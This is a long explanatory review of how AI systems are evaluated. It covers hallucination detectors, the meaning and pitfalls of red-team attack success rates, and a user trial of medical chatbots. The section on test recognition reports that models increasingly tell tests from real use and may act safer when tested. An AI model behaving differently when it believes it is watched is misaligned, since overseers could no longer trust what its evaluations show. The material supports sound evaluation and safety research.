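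Changing the labels greatly affected some detectors. For Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of about 31%. The paper reports the drop as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. The detector lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over random guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

This was the largest drop among 36 comparisons, and some scores rose. Semantic entropy's scores dropped less than most. Its average fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama.

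Janiak and colleagues then tested answer length alone as a detector, because wrong answers tended to be longer. When they gave the models a few example answers to follow, the average length of ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, better than four of the more complex detectors and close to the 0.732 for semantic entropy. For Llama, the variation in length between samples reached 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy.

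Answer length is unlikely to be a dependable safety check, because an operator could remove much of the signal by telling the model to keep its answers short. It is more useful as a minimum standard for other detectors. If a vendor's detector barely outperforms a word count, the vendor has not shown that the detector recognises false statements.

### Detectors on unfamiliar data

A probe learns from examples, so it might learn a pattern in them that has little to do with truth. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found strong signs of this in RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that human annotators checked against supplied documents. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarising news and writing descriptions of businesses from structured data.

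Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore wrote a trivial rule that flags every business description and nothing else. The rule scored 0.712 without checking whether any answer was true. ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses internal signals to estimate how far an answer relies on the supplied document, scored between 0.733 and 0.746.

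ReDeEP scored much lower within each task: 0.636 for questions, 0.577 for summaries and 0.395 for business descriptions, which is worse than chance. Much of its overall score seems to have come from telling the tasks apart. Internal signals would make that easy, since a simple probe could identify the structured-data task without error.

The researchers next took detectors that they had trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tried them on questions from SQuAD. These are the AUROC results for Llama 2 7B:

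| Detector | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Simple linear probe | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |

All four performed close to chance on the new data. Part of the drop may be due to differences in labelling, since people labelled the RAGTruth answers and another language model labelled the SQuAD answers. But the detectors also did worse when the researchers moved them between tasks within RAGTruth, where the labelling was the same. Farquhar and colleagues had also found that a probe on hidden states did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

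Dubanowska and colleagues tested fairly old and small models, and they don't claim that a general detector is impossible. They suggest that detectors for narrower, well-defined errors may do better, such as one that recognises when a model has no knowledge of the person in question. If a vendor trained its detector on encyclopaedia questions and a buyer wants to use it on insurance claims, the buyer can learn very little from the published score about how well it will work.

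### Sixteen detectors on one benchmark

Studies of detectors are hard to compare because they use different models, questions and labels. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on the same answers to 17 datasets, which include ordinary questions, summaries, mathematics, computer code and an agent's tool calls. The answers came from four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and some tests also used a 70-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o mini labelled every answer, and the researchers left out abstentions.

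The AUROC results below are for Llama 3.1 8B. SelfCheck-NLI tests whether several repeated answers support or contradict the main one.

| Task | SelfCheck-NLI | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Summaries | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
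| Agent's tool calls | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

The same detector can be very good at one task and weak at another. SAPLMA reached 0.93 on tool calls but only 0.67 on summaries, and no detector reached 0.70 on summaries for any of the four main models. The best detector also varied by model. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, text-only, probability-based and hidden-state detectors all averaged about 0.66. Asking a model to state its confidence generally worked much less well than comparing its repeated answers.

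Semantic entropy did much worse in Li and colleagues' tests than in those of Farquhar and colleagues. Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten, newer models and different labels, and they acknowledge that their versions of some detectors may not match the originals exactly. Even so, the gap matters to anyone choosing a detector, because a published score evidently depends on details that a product may not reproduce.

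Slower methods did not always detect hallucinations better. In a separate timing test on four datasets, perplexity took 4.5 seconds per hundred examples and had an average AUROC of 0.77, while semantic entropy took 444 seconds and averaged 0.64.

The benchmark results are probably better than the detectors would achieve in use. Li and colleagues trained SAPLMA and similar probes on 60% of each dataset and tested them on another part of the same dataset, so the high scores do not show whether those probes would work on unfamiliar material. The researchers also used the test data to decide whether a high or a low score should count as suspicious, which an operator would have to decide in advance. Some of the test sets are also very small. One coding dataset had only 33 usable examples for the smaller Llama model, and the 95% interval for perplexity ran from 0.30 to 0.77.

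Li and colleagues warn against treating OpenHalDet as certification that a detector is ready for direct use in high-stakes settings. An operator would also need to validate and calibrate the detector on the specific task, keep people involved in review, and monitor the results. Li and colleagues add that closed commercial models, very long texts and agents in extended conversations may produce different error patterns.

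### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even when a detector has a good AUROC, the share of its flags that are right depends on how common false answers are. AUROC doesn't account for this because it is based on comparing one wrong answer with one right answer at a time.

Suppose that 3% of a system's answers are false. An invented detector catches 80% of the false answers and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. For 1,000 answers, the numbers work out as follows:

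| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| True answers | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

Only 24 of the 121 flags are right, or about 20%. The false alarms outnumber the real errors because there are so many more true answers to flag by mistake. In general, if r is the share of answers that are false, d the share of false answers that the detector catches and f the share of true answers that it flags, then

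share of flags that are right = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

With the same detector, about 77% of flagged answers are actually false if 30% of all answers are false, but only 7% are if 1% of all answers are false. A detector can therefore look impressive on a benchmark of difficult questions and still produce mostly false alarms in a product that rarely makes mistakes. An operator who switches to a more accurate model should expect a larger share of the flags to be wrong, even if the detector works as well as before.

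The invented detector catches 80% of errors with a 10% false-alarm rate. If its ROC curve has the usual shape, its AUROC is at least 0.85, which is higher than nearly all the results in the main OpenHalDet tests.

A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer true answers but misses more false ones. If it caught 40% of the false answers and flagged only 1% of the true ones, about 55% of the flags would be correct, but 18 of the 30 false answers would get through instead of 6.

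### When an imperfect detector is worth having

How the operator uses a flag matters as much as how often the flag is right. If the system in the example sends flagged answers to a human reviewer, the reviewer reads 121 answers instead of 1,000 and has the chance to correct 24 of the 30 errors. A random selection of 121 answers would contain only three or four errors. Finding one error in every five answers is a good use of a reviewer's time if a mistake costs a customer money, but a poor one if the system recommends films.

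Blocking every flagged answer would be harder to justify. It would reduce false answers from 3% to about 0.7% of those users see, but also withhold 97 correct answers for every 24 wrong ones. Blocking makes more sense where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

The system might also send only the 121 flagged answers to a slower, more expensive check, such as a judge model that searches for evidence. If the judge had the same rates as the first detector and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 19 of the 24 real errors and about 10 of the 97 false alarms, so roughly two-thirds of the final flags would be right. However, 11 of the original 30 errors would now be missed. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, since both checks could easily fail on an obscure topic.

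The order of the checks also matters. If semantic entropy decides which answers go to the judge, an error that the model repeats consistently will not be sent, because it gets a low entropy score. An operator worried about such errors would do better to compare every answer with trusted documents and use semantic entropy as an additional check.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* similarly says that the aim in a clinic is to reduce the risk of hallucinations through several layers of safeguards, not to eliminate them, and it recommends semantic entropy as one possible safety gate. That seems reasonable as long as staff do not treat an unflagged answer as verified. In the invented example, 6 of the 879 unflagged answers are false, and these could include the most dangerous errors.

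To find out how many errors a detector misses, an operator has to check some of the answers it did not flag. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare. At the rate in the example, a reviewer would have to read about 150 unflagged answers to find one that was false.

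## What can red-teaming show, and what does an attack success rate mean?

When red-team testers provoke a harmful answer, the developer has an example of a failure to study and fix. Many testers also count their successes and publish an attack success rate. People use these rates to compare products, but a rate needs much more evidence than a single example does.

### Who attacks the system, and for how long

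*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to the Prussian army, which in the early nineteenth century played war games on a table with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. Computer-security teams later adopted the practice of asking colleagues to think like an opponent. In AI, the opponent is usually someone typing requests into a chat window.

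*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six published exercises on early systems such as Bing Chat and GPT-4. Some developers chose specialists in fields like law, healthcare and national security. Others used crowdworkers or people attending a public event, and some had one language model attack another. In two exercises, testing lasted six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Harms that take longer to provoke may therefore have gone untested. Automated attacks can run in far larger numbers, but the programs that score them are trained on existing datasets and detect only the kinds of harm those datasets contain.

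The choice of testers also matters. In the essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Microsoft researchers Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) report that OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4, mostly from cybersecurity and content moderation. A public event at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference drew over 2,000 volunteers, some of them children. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees who test their own company's product may have little training in law, history or other languages, and may not be free to discuss their findings in public.

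*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse collections of red-team prompts. Nineteen tested only single questions and answers, although people usually talk to a chatbot over several turns. The paper cites research in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn conversation in English. None of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. Most tried to find as many failures as possible and seldom asked which users a failure would hurt. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are better evidence about published research than about the private teams at large AI companies.

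Majumdar and colleagues object that most red-teaming attacks the model and ignores the organisation around it. They want red teams to ask whether the problem needs AI at all before anyone builds the system, and later to ask whether staff might rely too heavily on its answers. A team that only sends prompts to a model can't answer either question.

### Proving a fault and estimating a rate

If a tester gets a medical assistant to recommend a fatal dose, the transcript proves that the assistant can do this. The tester doesn't need a representative sample of questions or an agreed scoring rule, because anyone who knows the subject can see that the answer is dangerous. However, the transcript provides almost no evidence of how often patients would receive such an answer.

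An attack success rate is a claim about attacks in general, including the ones nobody tried. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the result of a medical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. Doctors care about these figures because they hope to learn about future patients. They would reject the comparison if one group's figure were for two-year survival and the other's for three-year survival, however many patients had taken part.

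Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that comparisons of attack success rates often contain a mismatch of this kind. They ask testers to state, before comparing anything, what counts as a success, which harmful goals the attackers are likely to have, and under what conditions the attackers work, including their resources and what they know about the system. Together these make up a threat model. Given a threat model, the success rate estimates the probability that an attacker of that kind achieves a goal of that kind. Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and the tests measure them accurately. In the published studies they reviewed, Chouldechova and colleagues often could not tell how the researchers had calculated the rate.

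### How the number of tries changes the rate

One of their cases is a 2023 paper in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared a new attack method with an established one on Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. The new method had a success rate of 0.89 and the established one 0.31, and Huang and colleagues concluded that theirs was more effective. But for each harmful goal, the established method produced a single final answer for the judge to score, while the new method produced 392 answers, from which a scoring program chose the most harmful-looking one.

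If each try has a chance p of succeeding, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A request that works once in a hundred tries (p = 0.01) has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (n = 392), since 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
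| 5% | 40% | 92% | Almost 100% |

The new method may still be better, but the published comparison can't show whether it is. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test in which both methods get 392 tries.

They also tested the effect of repetition alone. They put each of 160 requests from a 2024 study by Junjie Chu and colleagues to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 fifty times, in plain words. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 specialised attack methods on the same model, which was among the safest in their study. The best method had a success rate of 88%, and most stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that much of the apparent power of a sophisticated attack can come from the number of tries.

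The average success rate for one try isn't enough to predict the rate over many. For example, two models might each give harmful answers to an average of 20% of 100 requests on the first try. If the first model always complies with the same 20 requests and never with the other 80, its rate stays at 20% after fifty tries. If the second has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each try, its rate is practically 100% after fifty tries. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in experiments with Llama 2. Under most settings, the average for a single try stayed near 20%, but the rate over 49 tries rose sharply under some of those settings because more requests had a small chance of success instead of none.

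An attack success rate depends on its denominator. It is usually the percentage of goals that testers achieved, but *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) divides successes by the number of attempts. Suppose testers make 50 attempts at each of 100 goals and succeed exactly once on 40 of the goals. The rate is 40% by goals and 0.8% by attempts.

The most useful attack success rate for an operator is the one that matches how its likely attackers behave. Strangers can keep trying to break a free public chatbot for hours, so the rate over many tries is probably a better measure of the risk. If the operator suspends an account after three suspicious requests, the rate over three tries is more useful, at least until the attacker opens another account.

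### Which requests count as harmful

A high success rate can also mean that the requests were fairly innocent. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Even without any attack method, models complied with between 31% and 52% of them, and with 80% or more in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests would be harmless to answer, such as a question about how creators of adult content manage their online presence.

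They compared each of the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the requests asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign emails, without naming a candidate or a cause. In the sample answers published from the study by Chu and colleagues, Llama 3 refused the one request that clearly broke the policy. Yet that study had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as evidence that the models ignored OpenAI's ban. Ten requests are few, and the ratings are the researchers' own judgement, but they give reasons for each rating, which readers can check.

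The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of harm. A model that complies with 80% of political requests and 20% of criminal ones may look weaker on politics only because the political requests were milder. Chouldechova and colleagues think the comparison would make sense if both sets came from real requests to a product, because the rates would then measure how the product behaves in use.

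People often disagree about what is harmful. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by the risks they studied. Of these, 69 dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone would reject, such as leaking private data. The people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had the same difficulty in their daily work. Two couldn't decide whether a model that supplies the lyrics of a pop song has infringed copyright. Another found it hard to judge questions about cannabis because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. One researcher removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used test set, because he disagreed with their labels. Others who reused an existing test set tended to accept its definition of harm.

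### How errors by the judge distort the score

In large tests, a program usually judges the results. One interviewee had run a competition that produced more than 2 million chats, too many for people to read. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) explains that testers rarely have agreed right answers for such material, so they treat the program's judgments as correct.

A judge can make the same two kinds of error as a hallucination detector. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts. If a is the true success rate for single tries, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the score will on average be

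expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

They give the example of two equally safe systems, each with a true rate of 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from both, but it makes different kinds of mistake. Their figures imply the following error rates:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harmful answers that the judge catches (TPR) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
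| Harmless answers that it wrongly counts (FPR) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected score | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For System A the sum is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46, and for System B it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. A buyer would see a gap of 14 points and choose A, although the two are equally safe. A larger test would only make the buyer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

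As with detectors, false positives matter most when real cases are rare. If a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, a system with a true attack success rate of 1% has an expected measured rate of nearly 6%. If the developer halved the true rate, the expected measured rate would fall only to about 5.4%.

Repeated tries make false positives worse. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as harmful, checks 392 answers for each goal, and makes its mistakes independently, a model that never says anything harmful would have an attack success rate of about 98%. In practice, a judge probably repeats the same mistake on similar answers, so repeated tries would still inflate the rate, but by less.

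Testers can correct for these errors if they know their size. Rearranging the formula gives

a = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

which returns 0.5 for both systems in the example. To find the two error rates, people have to label a sample of answers from each system, since a judge that works well on one may misread another. Chouldechova and colleagues report that researchers seldom do this, and they ask for judge errors to appear separately for every system and attack method.

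Published results suggest that the choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, which used two judges to score attacks on two Anthropic models. A simple rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT model gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. The study also reported that its judges often mislabelled one of Claude 2.1's ways of refusing as a harmful answer, which seldom happened with other models.

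*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and then applied eight judging methods to the same answers. The reviewed papers often took their success criteria from earlier datasets or judges without stating them. In the experiment, the choice of judging method and cutoff changed the attack success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. The experiment used only two open models and English prompts from a single dataset, so it can't show how often rankings reverse in general.

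Human judges help, but they don't remove the difficulty. Interviewees in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues generally trusted human judgement more than a program's, yet only eight reported including any. Some answers began with a refusal and then gave the harmful material. Others gave fictional instructions for a weapon. A strict judge would count the fictional instructions as a successful attack because the model went along with the request, but a judge concerned with consequences would not, because nobody could use them. In biology, researchers have begun to study the further question of how much a real answer would help someone who lacks the skills, by giving novices a model and observing what they manage to do.

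### What a failed attack proves

Suppose that testers try hard and every attempt fails. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the solution is close to p = 3/n when n is reasonably large. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

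| Failed attempts | Highest plausible success rate | Successes this allows in a million similar attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

A thousand failed attacks in a row may be reassuring for a small internal tool. But if a chatbot receives a million such attempts a year, 3,000 of them could still succeed. To support a claim that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds, testers would need about 3 million failures in a row.

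The real bound is usually weaker than the table suggests. A judge that catches only 76% of harmful answers, like the one for System A, may have missed a success, which raises the bound from 3/n to about 3.9/n. Attempts are also seldom independent. Some researchers who spoke to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues complained that many prompts in AdvBench, another popular test set, differ only superficially. If a thousand prompts amount to 20 distinct ideas, and all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have made only 20 independent attempts and the bound is about 14%.

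The bound also doesn't cover attacks unlike those the testers tried. A thousand failed single-question attacks set no limit on what might happen in a long conversation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines how much a red-team result can show when the harm is rare, and which gaps in the evidence more data would close. It cites research by Broomfield and colleagues in which models that were safe under one form of a request failed under another with the same meaning. More attempts using the first form would not have revealed this. Real attackers can also choose whatever works, so the average success rate over a tester's list may not describe theirs.

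Retesting after a repair has a similar limit. If a developer trains its model to refuse the attacks that succeeded, the success rate will fall when the team runs them again. The lower rate shows that the repair worked on those attacks, but not how the next version handles others.

Bengio and colleagues warn that a team's failure to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low, since testers with limited access or resources often miss flaws. They add that research has cast doubt on whether red-teaming results are reproducible. The outcome can change considerably with the members of the team, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model. Two teams that report no successes may have put in very different amounts of effort, and if a report leaves out n, readers can't do even the simple calculation above.

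### Models that can tell a test from real use

These calculations also assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does with customers. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to. If a model refuses more often when its input looks like a test, its measured attack success rate will be lower than its rate with customers.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how Anthropic looked inside its own model for signs that it had recognised a test. These signs appeared in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16% of a test about destructive code, but in under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to take part. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts another case, in which a model's remarks that it was being tested were so frequent that an outside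 evaluator declined to assess whether its behaviour was safe.

A model that recognises a test may not behave differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) treats the link between recognition and behaviour as an open question and studies it in 37 open models. Recognition is also hard to measure reliably. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that rankings of models by their ability to spot a test can change depending on which model wrote the "real" conversations used for comparison. A prompt that brings out this ability well in one model can work little better than chance in another. For now, nobody can confidently adjust a published attack success rate for the effect of test recognition. An operator can reduce the problem by making test inputs resemble its own traffic and by checking the results against records of actual use.

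### The reply that red-teaming was never meant to certify safety

Many red-teamers would accept most of these criticisms but deny that they matter much, because their aim is to find faults so that developers can fix them. Feffer and colleagues quote an older text on red-teaming, by Wood and Duggan, which warns that it "is not an audit" and that treating it as one may make people less willing to share what they know about weaknesses. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, red-teaming uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Chouldechova and colleagues also exempt this kind of work from their argument, because a team that only wants examples isn't estimating a rate.

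The reply is a good defence of the search for faults, but it doesn't cover a company that puts a success rate in a sales document. It also doesn't fit the way companies and governments have talked about red-teaming. Gillespie and colleagues observe that announcements of new AI products often mention red-teaming to reassure the public. A 2023 US executive order, since withdrawn, required developers of models that posed serious risks to national security or public health to share their red-team results with the government.

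Outsiders also can't easily see what the findings lead to. None of the six exercises ended in a decision to withhold the model. That may have been reasonable if the developers had repaired the faults, but Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether they had, because the companies published few details of their repairs. Companies published examples of harmful behaviour from only half of the exercises. They have some reason for this caution, since a detailed report could help an attacker.

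A company can say which areas its testers covered without publishing its prompts. Feffer and colleagues ask that reports name the important risks a team knowingly left untested. If a pharmacy chain learned that the testers had spent six months on cyberattacks and never asked about drug doses, it would know to start its own tests with doses, and could run some of them with ordinary customers.

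## Do good test scores predict results when people use the system?

Tests with ordinary users can produce very different results from tests of a model alone. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where language models do well in doctors' exams and the public already asks them about symptoms. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks described earlier, worked with a different team on a trial that tested models on the same medical cases both alone and with users.

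### A trial with members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action. One scenario describes a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. It also includes relevant and irrelevant details of his daily life and medical history, so that participants had to work out what mattered.

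Participants imagined they were the patient and chose one of five actions: care for themselves at home, make a routine appointment with a family doctor (GP), get urgent primary care, go to a hospital emergency department, or call an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors had listed the conditions worth considering in each scenario, and naming any of them counted as correct.

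The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full text of every scenario directly to the models.

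| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly better than model users | No significant difference from model users |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users, with a 95% interval from 1.45 to 2.13. If model users were right about a third of the time, the control group was right about 47% of the time. The abstract says that model users were "no better than the control group" on both measures, which understates how much worse they did at naming conditions. Across the four groups, only 43% of the choices of action were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

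GPT-4o's users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't have exposed the problem.

### How correct advice disappeared

Bean and colleagues used the transcripts to find where the models' knowledge failed to reach the user. For each stage, the table gives the share of cases that included at least one relevant condition.

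| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Much of the drop between the first two rows seems to come from information that participants left out. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked about these details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

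Two people given the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care, which was correct because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages, but only the person who got the correct advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign of such a bleed. The dangerous answer therefore resulted partly from the missing detail and partly from the model's failure to ask about it.

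The models also made mistakes unrelated to missing information. In two of the 30 conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In another, the model recommended both a partial US telephone number and the Australian emergency number.

Participants then dropped many of the models' correct suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, but only about a third of final answers contained one. Even if every correct answer came from a model, participants kept at most about half of the correct suggestions. These were not easy to pick out, because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions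 at random.

Some people judged the advice by its tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others were more careful. One participant held back information to test the model's suggestions, and another steered Llama 3 to the right conclusion after it misread symptoms of kidney pain.

The error rate *e* in the formula for expected harm therefore depends on the users as well as the model. A test that supplies complete, well-written questions will underestimate *e* for a product whose users leave out information.

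However, the scoring rule may exaggerate the fall from 95% to about 34%. An answer earned full credit if it included any matching condition, which favours long lists, and the models may have listed more conditions when tested alone than people wrote down. This is less likely to affect the comparison with the control group, because people wrote both sets of answers.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

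Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark for people, which is about 60%. For each scenario, the researchers then compared each model's score on the related questions with its users' results.

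The exam score was higher than the users' score for naming conditions in all 30 comparisons, and higher than their score for choosing an action in 26. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results, so a developer couldn't reliably predict those results by subtracting a fixed amount, say 40 points, from every exam score.

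Simulated users looked more promising because they hold a conversation. In these tests, one language model plays the person asking for help and another gives the advice. Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o a scenario and told it to consult each of the three models as a patient with no medical knowledge. They ran 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, well above the results for real people. Their choices also varied much less than real people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one, whereas real people often disagreed.

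The simulation also did not clearly predict which scenarios real users would struggle with. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real users scored only about 2 to 3 points higher at choosing an action. The researchers found no relationship between simulated and real scores for naming conditions. These estimates are rough because each uses only ten scenarios. For example, the estimate for GPT-4o users' choice of action was 3.3 points, give or take 2.5.

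A better simulation may be possible. The simulated patient had instructions to write short messages in everyday language, but none to forget symptoms or misjudge their importance, as real people do. A developer could try to add those habits, but would still need conversations with real people to check that the simulation matches them. HalluHard, the benchmark of long answers, also uses a language model to write the user's follow-up questions, so its results could differ from those with human users for similar reasons.

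### Newer models and real illness

The most obvious objection to the UK trial is that much stronger models have replaced the three it tested since Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports on a later study in which Gemini answered 97.4% of US medical licensing questions correctly. But the models in the trial already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could raise that figure only slightly. It could help more with choosing an action, which the models alone got right only 56.3% of the time.

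A newer model could also help users more by asking better questions and giving clearer advice, skills that exam scores don't measure. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions that patients might ask about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three models sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was and made major safety errors, particularly in acute and high-risk cases. This study had no patients using the models either, and the paper says that its results don't establish that unsupervised use is safe. A company that believes its current model has closed the gap would need a trial with users to show it. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better benchmark scores will lead to better results for real users.

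The participants were also pretending to be ill, and were paid £2.25 for taking part. Someone in real pain knows where it hurts and has more reason to read the advice carefully, so the participants may have left out more details than real patients would. But they had their symptoms written in front of them and weren't frightened, which probably made the task easier. The control group was acting too, so acting doesn't readily explain why model users did worse than that group at naming conditions, unless it makes chatting with a model harder than searching.

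What the trial measured limits its conclusions more than the participants' acting does. Going to the right place for care matters more to a patient's health than naming the right condition, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they chose the right place. The trial is good evidence that these models failed to help people assess the scenarios, but it only weakly supports the claim that they would make patients sicker.

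### High biology scores and a real laboratory

Test scores made the models in the medical trial look more helpful than they were, but scores can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AI companies and governments worry that a model with expert knowledge of biology could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, and current models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) investigated how much this knowledge helps beginners do hands-on biology work.

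The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups had four hours of training in how to use such models. Participants then worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without instructions or help from staff. The tasks were versions of the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

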